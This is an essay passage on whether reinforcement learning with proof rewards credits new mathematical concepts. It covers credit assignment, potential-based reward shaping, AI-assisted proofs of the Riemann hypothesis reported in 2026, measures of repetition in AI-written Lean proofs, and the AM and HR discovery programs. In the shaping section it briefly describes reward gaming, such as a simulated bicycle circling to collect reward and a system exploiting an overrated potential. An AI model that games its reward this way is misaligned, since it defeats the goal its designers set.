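The other obstacle is noise. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a single final reward gets sparser and noisier per step as the task gets longer. Zhang's survey of credit assignment for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), gives typical lengths of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens for an attempt at a hard competition problem and 100,000 to 500,000 for agents that work on software. Zhang cautions that no universal formula relates the noise to the length, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the attempts vary.

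Noise does the most to hide definitions that help a little with many things, and much of the value of a general theory may be of that kind. Suppose attempts that use a certain definition succeed 30% of the time and the rest succeed 25% of the time. Separating that difference from luck (by two standard errors) takes about 640 attempts of each kind. If the model writes the definition in one attempt out of a thousand, collecting 640 attempts that use it takes 640,000 attempts. If the definition adds only one percentage point, about 15,000 attempts of each kind are needed. But if nothing works without the colouring and 30% of attempts work with it, a few dozen attempts are enough.

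*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's feedback to reward each tactic separately. Only the tactics from the first error onwards count as wrong, so an attempt that defines the colouring correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake would no longer lose credit for the definition. But the feedback covers only validity, so the useless colouring by multiples of 5 would earn the same credit.

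ByteDance also uses a second model, which writes outlines that break a theorem into lemmas. An outline gets a reward of 1 if it has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check of its structure and scores high enough with an AI judge, and −1 otherwise. The judge considers, among other things, whether the lemmas make the theorem easier to prove. This rewards structure before any proof is complete, but only if the structure is useful for the theorem at hand.

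Even perfect credit assignment within one proof would undervalue a definition that helps with later proofs. Zhang defines a step's credit as the difference in expected reward between taking that step and taking an alternative from the same point. This difference depends on the horizon, meaning how far the comparison runs. If the comparison stops at the end of the proof, it gives the definition's exact value for that proof but leaves out its value for later ones. Reducing noise in the estimates doesn't fix a short horizon, and neither problem is close to solved. *From Outcomes to Steps* (October 2026) still calls reliable credit for decisions far from the final reward a central challenge.

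### Problems in the old language

Even with longer episodes and better credit assignment, the choice of training problems can leave little use for new definitions. ByteDance trained its prover on public collections of formal statements and on textbooks it had translated into Lean. It then dropped statements the model could already prove easily and those it could not prove with any of its prompts. The model learns little from such statements, so dropping them makes sense for training, but it also removes the problems for which a new theory would matter most. The remaining theorems are ones the model can sometimes prove with the concepts it already has.

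Textbook statements also use only concepts that are already defined. Michael Artin's first theorems about étale cohomology beyond H¹ could not have been on any list of problems in 1955, because nobody had defined étale cohomology yet. Eliminability means that such theorems can be translated into the older vocabulary, but the translations would be extremely long, and nobody would have had a reason to write them down. A reward for proofs on a fixed list therefore misses a large part of a new concept's value, which is to suggest new questions.

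Barkeshli and colleagues propose replacing the fixed list with an unlimited supply of problems. One could draw Diophantine equations (polynomial equations to solve in whole numbers) at random and reward a system for finding the solutions of each or showing that this is intrinsically hard. A system that discovered general methods would get better at the task, so a theory could increase its reward over thousands of problems. This deals well with the thirteenth problem. But the questions would still all be about equations, so a concept that mainly opened up some other subject would receive no reward.

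Letting a system create its own definitions does not remove the difficulty either. The program by Tsoukalas and colleagues does this, but its outside reward is 1 when it produces a concept from a list of well-known ones and 0 for anything else, including a concept that mathematicians had never thought of.

### What shared weights can learn

The argument so far leaves out what carries over from one episode to the next. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the model uses the same weights on every problem. Suppose that a habit, such as looking for a quantity that no move can change, raises the success rate from 30% to 32% across 10,000 training problems, giving 200 extra proofs. The updates from those problems push the weights in the same direction while much of the noise cancels, so training reinforces the habit even if the model never names it.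 The work of learning the habit is spread over all the problems, as the work of developing a theory should be.

This is the best reply to the charge of bias, and good evidence supports it. While ByteDance trained its prover, the share of training statements it proved rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and its attempts shortened from around 28,000 tokens to 17,000. Later versions searched Mathlib less but got better results, and ByteDance suggests that the model had absorbed knowledge it used to look up. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, most of the improvement came from ordinary rewards and shared weights. Prompting alone got a small model to at most 29% on the household tasks, 3% on shopping and 8% on science. The best method that trained on each task separately, with no notes and no reward for later tasks, reached 84%, 77% and 46%. Training with notes raised this to 86%, 84% and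 55%.

Barkeshli and colleagues use the term "soft abstractions" for common patterns that nobody has formalised but that an agent can hold in its weights and use to speed up its search. They suspect that these matter more in analysis, where work is harder to package into reusable lemmas than it is in algebra. Erdős's advice to try a random example is similar know-how, and a proof reward can train an agent to use it.

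But training reinforces a habit only if it already increases reward within single episodes. In the example, an attempt that builds the 100-unit theory for one 12-unit problem does no better than a direct attempt and may run out of time. Training therefore doesn't favor such attempts, however many problems it averages over. The weights could accumulate a large theory if every small piece immediately helped prove some theorem. The history of the Weil conjectures suggests that we can't rely on this, since abelian categories and schemes had settled none of the four conjectures when Grothendieck introduced these concepts.

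A skill in the weights also doesn't do everything a written concept does. Other people and programs can read a written definition, check it, state new theorems with it and build further definitions on it, but they can't import a model's intuition into Mathlib. If a prover writes a good definition during an attempt and the definition is discarded afterwards, the weights may make the prover more likely to write something similar. But the prover still has to write it again in the next attempt, and the reward gives no signal that storing it would have been better.

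### Paying for a theory in advance

If a theory's benefits come too late, one could estimate them and reward the system at once. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such extra rewards reward shaping, and it is easy to get wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on a paper of the same name, cites a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the starting point and collect the reward on every lap. A flat bonus for each new definition would similarly encourage a system to produce definitions without ever proving anything.

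Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. For every move from a state s to a state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. They proved that the best policy with these extra rewards is also the best policy without them, and vice versa. They also proved that this is the only safe form in general. For any other kind of extra reward, some problem exists in which it makes a worse policy look best.

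The reason is easiest to see without a discount. Along any path the intermediate terms cancel, so the extra rewards add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. A bicycle that rides in a circle, for example, gains potential on one half of the lap and loses the same amount on the other. If Φ is zero at the end, every path from the same start gets the same total extra reward, so the ranking of the paths doesn't change.

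Suppose an episode contains 20 problems from the earlier example, with a reward of −1 for each unit of computation. Let Φ be 8 times the number of problems left if the theory exists, and 0 if it does not. Building the theory at the start takes 100 units of computation and raises Φ from 0 to 160, so the net reward is +60. Each problem solved afterwards lowers Φ by 8. The table compares these rewards with the plain reward, and includes a theory that turns out to be useless although it raises Φ by the same amount.

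| | No theory | Useful theory, plain | Useful theory, shaped | Useless theory, plain | Useless theory, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building it | 0 | −100 | +60 | −100 | +60 |
| Each problem | −12 | −4 | −12 | −12 | −20 |
| Total for 20 problems | −240 | −180 | −180 | −340 | −340 |

With the plain reward, a learner has to get through at least thirteen problems before the useful theory increases its total reward. With the shaped reward, it receives the theory's whole advantage of 60 as soon as the theory exists, and each problem then yields the same reward as it would have without the theory. The totals are the same under both rewards, even if Φ is mistaken, so a learner that keeps trying will eventually find out that the useless theory lowers its total. But it will have wasted time, because the useless theory first gave it a gain of 60.

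This protection depends on how the episode ends. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) showed that the extra rewards over an episode of N steps add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_N the last. Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, but γᴺΦ(s_N) can differ, so the potential Φ has to be zero wherever an episode stops. In one of his examples, a program can finish in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with no reward and a potential of 1,000. For any γ above about 0.1, the extra rewards lead it to choose the state with no reward.

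This removes the benefit for a prover that works on one theorem per episode. Any bonus for building the theory is subtracted when the proof ends, so the total is −104 for any Φ. The theorem guarantees this, since the best policy for a single 12-unit problem is not to build the theory. A developer who wants the theory anyway can either run episodes that span many problems, where Φ only speeds up learning, or let the system keep the bonus at the end of each proof, which makes Φ part of the goal. In the second case, mistakes in Φ no longer cancel out, and a system can gain reward from whatever Φ overrates.

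Either way, the difficulty is now in estimating Φ. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with Φ built into its initial value estimates. Shaping thus amounts to giving the learner a first guess at those values. Klassen notes that the ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy, which would make learning easy. In a simple maze, the distance to the exit is a reasonable approximation. Mathematics has no known equivalent, and Barkeshli and colleagues describe how to reward the creation of abstractions as "still an open research problem".

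One candidate is the interestingness measure of Tsoukalas and colleagues, which they define as an estimate of an item's value given the theory so far. Their program receives this score, rather than the change in a potential, whenever it creates an item, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues does not apply. Their safeguard is instead to select measures by how many of the listed concepts each one helps the program find.

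## What systems rewarded for proofs have produced

If a reward for proofs gives too little credit for new concepts, systems trained on it should solve most problems with existing ones. The opposing view is that hard enough problems will lead to new theory anyway, because a system that can't find a proof with existing concepts gets no reward until it develops better ones. On this view, a developer who wants new theory only has to set harder problems.

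The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers from 1859, was the standard example of such a problem. Understanding AI reports that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians prize it partly because "we're pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to prove it, or a new connection made between two separate areas. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude.

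That proof and the results before it allow only a rough test of both views, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models learn from many signals besides checked proofs, and mathematicians steered some of the work.

### Known tools in new places

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. With spacing 1/5 it has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5². Four of them are five steps away along the grid lines, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other. In 1946 Paul Erdős built grids like this using numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in far more ways than 25 can. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for large n the number of pairs stays below n^1.01, or below n to any other fixed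 power above 1.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this conjecture. According to *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), the counterexample borrows ideas from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. The essay adds that an expert in that field would probably have found a counterexample by looking for one. But most people who worked on the problem were trying to prove the conjecture, and number theorists had no special reason to look at it. The new element was the connection between an existing problem and existing ideas from number theory.

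Results on the Riemann hypothesis followed the same pattern until the autumn. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the primes are spread, which can be measured with the von Mangoldt sum. This sum adds log p for every power of a prime p up to X. For X = 10 the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7, or about 7.8. In general the sum is close to X, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the error growing hardly faster than √X. Riemann traced the error to the zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. A zero with real part σ produces an error that grows like X^σ, so the hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, which puts them on a single line called the critical line.

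In August 2026 Alpöge and Furman used Claude to show that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on this line, up from a previous record of slightly over 5/12. The argument adapts one from 1973 in which Hugh Montgomery assumed the hypothesis itself. The paper, which lists Claude as its author, replaces that assumption with an inequality about matrices and a nineteenth-century theorem about quadratic forms, and it takes its analysis from earlier papers. Ye (2026) then reached the same bound in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, using older work by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether somebody could have combined those papers 26 years before Claude.

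In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The announcement came within hours of a progress report by Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Alpöge. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were following a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. After this result, Ruthenis wrote in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a series of online comments, that all AI mathematics so far was "conceptually stale". Ruthenis argued that the results were hard to assemble but came from known approaches and explained little.

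On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model. One of them proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which allows zeros off the critical line but keeps all of them at least some fixed distance from real part 1. Nobody had proved this for any distance, however small. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called it a colossal shock. But he also told a reporter, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that the proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with" and had perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to combine. He was judging only one of the hundreds of manuscripts, but his description fits the predicted bias well.

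### What Claude contributed to the Riemann proof

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note. A day later, two groups from the Lean community confirmed that it was correct. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof.

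The blog thezvi quotes much of Alpöge's note, which calls the argument a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's. In the 1960s Stepanov found an elementary way to prove the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, the case that Weil's third conjecture generalises. His method constructs a nonzero polynomial of low degree that vanishes several times over at every point to be counted. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so one of degree 1,000 that vanishes ten times over at each point can do so at no more than 100 points.

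A function vanishes several times over at a point when the function and at least its first derivative are zero there. For example, x³ vanishes three times over at 0, because x³ and its first two derivatives are all zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, and Alpöge writes that this kind of multiplicity is hard to find among them.

Alpöge says he chose the direction and was trying to combine two ideas from a toy setting, a simpler problem of the same shape. In that setting, one of the ideas already gave a very simple proof of a celebrated relative of the Riemann hypothesis. This was apparently Pierre Deligne's theorem completing the Weil conjectures, in the more general form he published in 1980. A footnote in Alpöge's note suggests a new proof of it, and Dingxin Zhang's *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II* (2026) writes the argument out in five pages.

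Like Deligne, Dingxin Zhang bounds a number α by bounding its powers αⁿ and letting n grow. The new part is how to bound the powers, which comes down to a sum over n variables, each running over a field with q elements. Each term contains a complex number of absolute value 1 whose direction depends on

x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xₙ₋₁xₙ.

If the other factors in each term have absolute value at most 1, the sum can't exceed qⁿ, the number of terms. But each variable in the expression is linked to the next, so the sum can be computed one variable at a time, as a chain of Fourier transforms. Each transform multiplies the size by only √q, and the total is at most q^((n+1)/2). With q = 5 and n = 10, the sum has about 9.8 million terms but a size of at most about 7,000. If the expression linked the variables only in separate pairs, as in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + …, the bound would be about 175,000, which is too weak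 for the rest of the proof. The proof therefore depends on the choice of a chain, much as the chessboard proof depended on the choice of colouring.

The proof is elementary only in this central step, which replaces the hard part of Deligne's argument. Dingxin Zhang points out that it still needs the formalism of étale cohomology from the 1960s, including Grothendieck's trace formula and a theorem of Michael Artin's.

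Alpöge says that, for the whole numbers, these ideas suggested a chain of theta lifts. An automorphic form is a function with so many symmetries that its values on one small region determine it everywhere. A theta lift, which number theorists have used since the 1970s, turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another. Claude suggested making the chain √X lifts long for a von Mangoldt sum of length X, with each lift imitating one unit of Stepanov's multiplicity. For primes up to a trillion, the chain would have a million lifts. Alpöge expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and wrote that there were tens of such moments.

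This account comes from one of the proof's creators, who works for the company that makes Claude. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged having a limited grasp of some of the mathematics, and the Hindustan Times quotes a footnote warning that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". His timeline begins with OpenAI's 6 October announcement of a determinant based on Stepanov's method, so the two Riemann proofs may have more in common than Keating first thought.

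### Explanations published since

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published two shorter Lean proofs of the same results. According to Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026), the compact version is about 76,000 lines long and the one meant to be readable is 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that his account connects the primes with elliptic curves (curves like y² = x³ + x + 1), a special symmetry of some of these curves, and theta functions.

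One central idea in that account is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. As a simple example, a nonzero whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is at least 1,048,576, so one that is smaller than a million and divisible by 2²⁰ must be 0. Divisibility and size play the roles that repeated vanishing and degree play for Stepanov's polynomials.

MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes a reformulation that Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted in a six-page note on 2 December. Holtz considers a certain weighted sum over primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She weights the value at j⁴ by 4j³, roughly the gap to the next fourth power. If the total stays below a certain bound, the Riemann hypothesis follows, because any zero off the critical line would eventually push the total over the bound. Holtz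 proves this implication using only results from before 20 November. To prove the bound, which is the hard part, the note relies on the Lean proof with its chain of theta lifts.

A proof checker could confirm Holtz's implication, but it could equally confirm that the hypothesis follows from some other bound that nobody can prove. The reformulation is valuable because it uses a bound that turned out to be provable. Holtz extracted the reformulation from the finished proof, with help from ChatGPT, after the theorem had passed its check.

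### Whether the problem forced new theory

Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Rubinstein's account suggests that the proof makes a new connection, but whether it also contains a new type of mathematics is still open. Elliptic curves, theta functions and theta lifts are long-established objects, though a chain of √X lifts is a surprising way to use them. James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, said in the week of the announcement that it was too early to tell how much of the proof was "a deep conceptual kind of theory-building breakthrough" and how much used existing techniques.

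Some mathematicians were harsher. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. A column in The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, quotes Tao as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work. Neither complaint shows that the proof contains no new ideas, because it can be hard to tell whether a 17-million-line file contains an important concept.

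A better test is whether the method makes other results easier to prove, since that is what a theory is for. The early signs are good: the same argument proves the generalised hypothesis, and the related footnote shortened the proof of a famous theorem of Deligne's. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of some larger number systems. Its Lean code passes the check but assumes three results from the literature, and Root.cz notes that someone still has to confirm that the code states them correctly. So far the method looks more like Vitali Milman's use of random cross-sections, a technique that transfers to other problems, than like Grothendieck's schemes, which gave geometers a new kind of object to study.

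The Riemann proof is therefore fair evidence that working on a hard problem can lead to a new method. It is weaker evidence that the problem's difficulty was enough by itself, because Alpöge supplied the toy setting and the analogy, and nobody has reported what Claude would have done without them.

The general claim also has a flaw. As the earlier example with work limits showed, a pass-or-fail reward favours building a theory only when the direct proof is out of the system's reach. As systems search further, fewer problems are hard enough to force them to build one. A system that can write 17 million lines of Lean can write some very long proofs instead.

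The Schneier on Security essay was written after the August Riemann result but before the others. It said that no AI had yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem, and that AI results so far were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. It also called these results relatively low-hanging fruit and said that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. The November result made the last two judgments out of date, since experienced mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. No one has yet identified a new framework of this kind developed by an AI, but that is no longer evidence that AI can't develop one, because the best candidate is only two weeks old and experts are still reading it.

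### Repetition in AI-written proofs

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, used a program to measure tens of thousands of Lean proofs rather than relying on famous cases, which depend on what experts happen to have read. The sample covers 96 projects chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics. Aryal compared them with Mathlib, the code of two human research efforts, and smaller collections from other AI systems.

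The measure concerns intermediate claims, which a proof can establish once and cite several times or argue again wherever it needs them. Aryal's program first undoes the author's choices by copying the proof of each claim into every place that cites it. (A few Mathlib proofs would become more than 2³⁰⁰ times as long, so the program computes the sizes without writing the proofs out.) It then finds identical pieces in the expanded proof and calculates how short the proof could become if each piece worth naming had a name. Naming a piece of p steps that occurs u times saves (u − 1)p steps and adds u + 1, so it is worthwhile when (u − 1)p > u + 1. For example, naming a piece of 10 steps that occurs three times saves 20 steps and adds 4.

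Suppose an expanded proof has 1,000 steps. Naming every worthwhile piece would cut it to 500, and the author's useful claims cut it to 707. Aryal counts each halving as one bit, so the author achieved 0.5 bits of the 1 bit of saving available, a realised share of 50%. The share for a whole collection is the total saving achieved divided by the total available. The table also shows how many proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims.

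| Collection | Realised share, all proofs | Realised share, proofs without automation | Proofs that their claims make longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research code | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing, by the AI system Gauss | 14% | 33% | 50% |

OpenAI's model states claims that don't shorten the proof, usually because the proof uses them only once. It also repeats arguments that it could have named and reused.

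The savings are small, however. On average, naming every worthwhile piece would shorten an expanded OpenAI proof by about 8%, and the model's own claims shorten it by about 2.4%. For Mathlib, the figures are about 2.7% and 2%. OpenAI's proofs therefore save slightly more through their claims than Mathlib's do, but this is a smaller share of the possible saving because they contain much more repetition.

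The measure also misses most of what makes a concept useful. It counts two pieces as the same only if they are identical, whereas a mathematician's lemma is usually a general statement that applies to different cases. For example, a proof that applies the lemma "every domino covers one white square" to 31 different dominoes produces 31 different pieces, so the program detects no repetition and gives the lemma no credit. The measure does not assess definitions either. In Mathlib, proofs that reuse a claim of the form "if A then B" have less repetition to compress than proofs that reuse only simpler claims. Aryal suggests that such claims serve abstraction instead of compression.

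Aryal repeated the analysis at the level of whole projects, treating each project's own lemmas as the claims. Copying every lemma into the places that cite it would multiply the size of the median project by about 2.1 in Mathlib and 2.8 in OpenAI's library, and the difference is not statistically significant. By this measure, however, OpenAI's model reuses its lemmas about as much as people do.

### The reward, the language and the lack of tidying

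A pass-or-fail reward may encourage long proofs, because it doesn't penalise a repeated argument or an unnecessary claim. If writing down many small claims helps a model find a proof, training will reinforce the habit even though it makes the proof longer. This fits the counts, since the median OpenAI project has 1.2 intermediate claims per 100 steps, compared with 0.64 in the human research code and 0.36 in Mathlib. But Aryal compared finished proofs and did not vary the training, so the study can't show that the reward caused the habit.

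Lean itself accounts for part of the gap in realised share between OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib's. Some Lean tactics search for an argument automatically and write out a long, repetitive one that no author can reorganise. OpenAI's proofs call these tactics 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Mathlib's. Excluding every proof that calls them narrows the gap from 42 percentage points to 31. The gap between OpenAI's proofs and the human research code hardly changes, falling from 30 points to 27. People wrote that code in Lean too, so the language can't explain most of the difference.

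The lack of tidying is harder to rule out. Mathlib's reviewers shorten proofs and rewrite them in a house style before accepting them, while OpenAI's library is closer to raw output. The human research code offers a partial check, because its authors wanted particular results and didn't have to meet Mathlib's standards. Without automation it achieves 82% of the available saving, almost as much as Mathlib, so review alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. However, that comparison covers only 11 projects from two efforts, and their authors may well have tidied as they went.

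Alpöge admitted that the original code for the Riemann proof was "full of garbage", and within five days Sernau and colleagues had removed more than 99% of it. Claude did much of that work, so the length of the first version doesn't mean the model couldn't write a shorter one. HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis*, a summary of a German news report, notes that the revision went beyond cleaning up the code, though.

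The effects of tidying and of the reward are also hard to separate, because a reward based only on the check does little to encourage tidying. Aryal cites ProofOptimizer, which trains a model to simplify proofs and more than halves their length on competition problems. One could measure the realised share of the same proofs before and after such a pass, or of the Riemann proof in its original and shortened versions. If the share rose to the human level, that would suggest the proofs had only lacked tidying, which a developer can ask for after the proof is done. If it stayed low, the model would be failing to notice repetition even when asked to remove it. Comparing lengths alone would not be enough, since the readable version of the Riemann proof is about four times as long as the compact one.

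## Scoring new concepts by rules, from AM to FERMAT

Some programs create concepts, score each one immediately, and then spend their time on those with the highest scores. Researchers call such a score an interestingness measure. It doesn't require a theorem or a proof, so unlike a proof reward, it could reward a definition as soon as it is written. But the score can only be a guess about what the definition will later make possible.

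### How AM rediscovered the primes

Lenat (1976) described the program AM in his Stanford thesis, *AM*. The program started with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as union and equality. It had no concept of number and no means of proving anything. AM stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, worth and so on, and most slots started blank. A list called the agenda held possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it and a priority based on those reasons. AM repeatedly took the task with the highest priority and applied whichever of its 242 rules of thumb were relevant. A rule could fill in a slot, add a task to the agenda or create a new concept.

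In the run that Lenat describes, AM had defined the natural numbers by its 44th task and multiplication by its 57th. It found the primes soon afterwards:

1. Task 65 was to find examples of the divisors of a number. The agenda listed three reasons: AM had no examples yet, multiplication had a high rating, and AM had only just defined the concept. It found 26 examples, such as 6, with divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6.
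2. One rule tells AM to look for inputs that give extreme outputs, so task 66 was to look for numbers with very few divisors. AM found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three, and created a new concept for each of these two kinds.
3. AM took one number with three divisors, 49, and looked up which other concepts it belonged to. It was odd and a perfect square. When AM checked the other ten numbers, they were all squares but not all odd.
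4. Task 67 was to look at the square roots of these numbers. They all had exactly two divisors, as 7 does, and the converse held too. AM put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand. It raised the rating of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, that of numbers with three divisors from 200 to 700, and that of the divisors operation from 300 to 400.

The numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes. The rule about extreme outputs isn't specific to numbers, and when AM applied it to set intersection, it produced the concept of disjoint sets, whose intersection is empty. AM later conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

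Step 4 is a crude form of credit assignment. Two new concepts turned out to be connected, so AM raised the ratings of both and passed some credit back to the operation they came from. Most of its ratings rested on less evidence. In *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh counted 43 rules for rating concepts, 33 of which derive a concept's interest from the interest of something else. Under one of these, a concept is interesting if it is closely related to a very interesting concept. Of the other ten, one favours concepts that AM has reached in more than one way, and another marks a concept as dull if several attempts have turned up few examples.

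These rules undervalued some concepts and overvalued others. AM defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, found no obvious properties, and dropped it. It also spent time on numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way, which Lenat thought was probably fruitless. Lenat blamed the general problem of having to rate each concept in advance, when often only hindsight could show its value. AM's performance got worse as it moved further from its starting concepts.

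### Why AM appeared to work

It is hard to tell how much the ratings contributed. In one experiment, Lenat made AM alternate between the task with the highest priority and a task chosen at random, which slowed it down by a factor of two. AM would have slowed down that much if the random tasks had achieved nothing, so the result suggests that the priorities helped AM choose productive tasks. But even the random tasks came from the agenda, where some rule had already suggested them.

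A user watching AM could also tell it that a concept was interesting by naming the concept. Colton and colleagues write that AM relied heavily on this help, because it had room to invent only about 170 concepts. Lenat says that the user never redirected AM in the run above, but the user did name the new numbers "Primes" right after task 67. The primes' rating had already reached 600, so AM had singled them out without this hint. The hint may still have influenced what came next, including the conjecture about products of primes.

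Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in an article also titled *AM*, used the program to illustrate a wider complaint that much artificial intelligence research built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". According to Colton and colleagues, Ritchie and Hanna particularly criticized AM's methods and the accuracy of Lenat's description. Lenat had acknowledged condensing some rules and tidying the transcripts' wording for readability. But his thesis argued that a fairly small set of general rules can guide discovery, and readers can't judge that claim without knowing exactly what the program's rules did. Rediscovering the primes, for example, is much less impressive if a rule already contains most of the answer.

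*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, was the next article in the same issue of the journal and gave Lenat's own revised account. Lenat had first blamed AM's decline on its inability to find new rules of thumb for the new subjects it reached, and had built a successor, Eurisko, to learn such rules. That turned out to be much harder than expected. Lenat and Brown now gave a crucial role to the way AM represented concepts.

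AM wrote its definitions as short programs in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. In *EURISKO*, Lenat called it good fortune that small changes to the text of these programs often produced another meaningful concept. For example, AM replaced y with x in its definition of x times y, which gave the square of x. It did this with a general rule that applied to any operation with two inputs of the same kind.

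On this account, AM did well partly because many of the concepts it could reach were worth having, which can make even a rough score look good. The same score might fail in a subject where most small changes to a definition produce nonsense, so AM's success with elementary numbers is weak evidence that its ratings would work elsewhere.

### HR's production rules and scores

HR, a program that Colton and colleagues began in the 1990s, has a simpler and more explicit design. It stores each concept as a table of examples and makes new concepts with ten production rules, each of which turns one or two tables into another. The table below shows how to build the primes from multiplication in this way, using the numbers 1 to 6. The rule names come from FERMAT, a later program whose rules follow HR's.

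| Rule | Concept | Result for 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting concept | x × z = y | 14 rows, such as 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Exists: require only that some z works | x divides y | 14 pairs, such as 2 and 6 |
| Size: count the values of x for each y | the number of divisors of y | 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 4 |
| Specialize: fix the count at 2 | y is prime | 2, 3, 5 |

Someone who knows which concept to aim for can reach it in only three steps. HR has no such target, and it can often turn a single concept into about 20 others and combine any two concepts into a third. It therefore scores concepts to decide which to develop next. Each score is a weighted sum, and the user sets the weights.

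Novelty is high if few earlier concepts sort the examples into the same groups. Comprehensibility is high if HR built the concept from few earlier ones. Parsimony is high if the concept's table is small. Applicability measures how many of the known examples the concept covers.

HR also scores conjectures. When two concepts have identical tables, it conjectures that they are equivalent and passes the statement to a theorem prover. The conjecture's surprisingness is the fraction of the concepts used to build the two that were used in only one of them. Suppose one definition of the primes uses multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors, and another uses multiplication, divisibility, equality and "greater than". Together they use five concepts and share two, so the surprisingness is 3/5. HR uses a conjecture's scores to rescore the concepts in it, much as AM raised the rating of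 the primes.

The chessboard shows how little these scores can detect. The colouring that solves the puzzle and the useless one based on multiples of 5 each take two steps to build from addition, multiplication and divisibility, so they are equally comprehensible. Both are novel if no earlier concept sorts the squares in the same way. The useful colouring scores higher on applicability because it covers 32 of the 64 squares and the other covers 15, while the useless one scores higher on parsimony because its table is smaller. Neither difference has anything to do with dominoes. A program can also get a perfect score for applicability by defining squares whose row and column numbers add up to at least 2, since every square meets that condition.

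Programs can measure the same property of a concept but rate it differently. Colton and colleagues give the example of even primes. One program might rate this concept as interesting because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime, while another might rate it as dull because it has only one example.

HR nevertheless produced some new mathematics. It found 14 interesting number sequences that were missing from the standard encyclopedia of integer sequences, and all but one were believed to be new. It also led to theorems about these sequences. One is that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then the number of divisors is also prime. For example, 16 has five divisors (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), which add up to 31, and both 5 and 31 are prime. This is good evidence that simple scores can lead to concepts nobody had recorded, though absence from an encyclopedia is a much weaker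 test than usefulness in later proofs.

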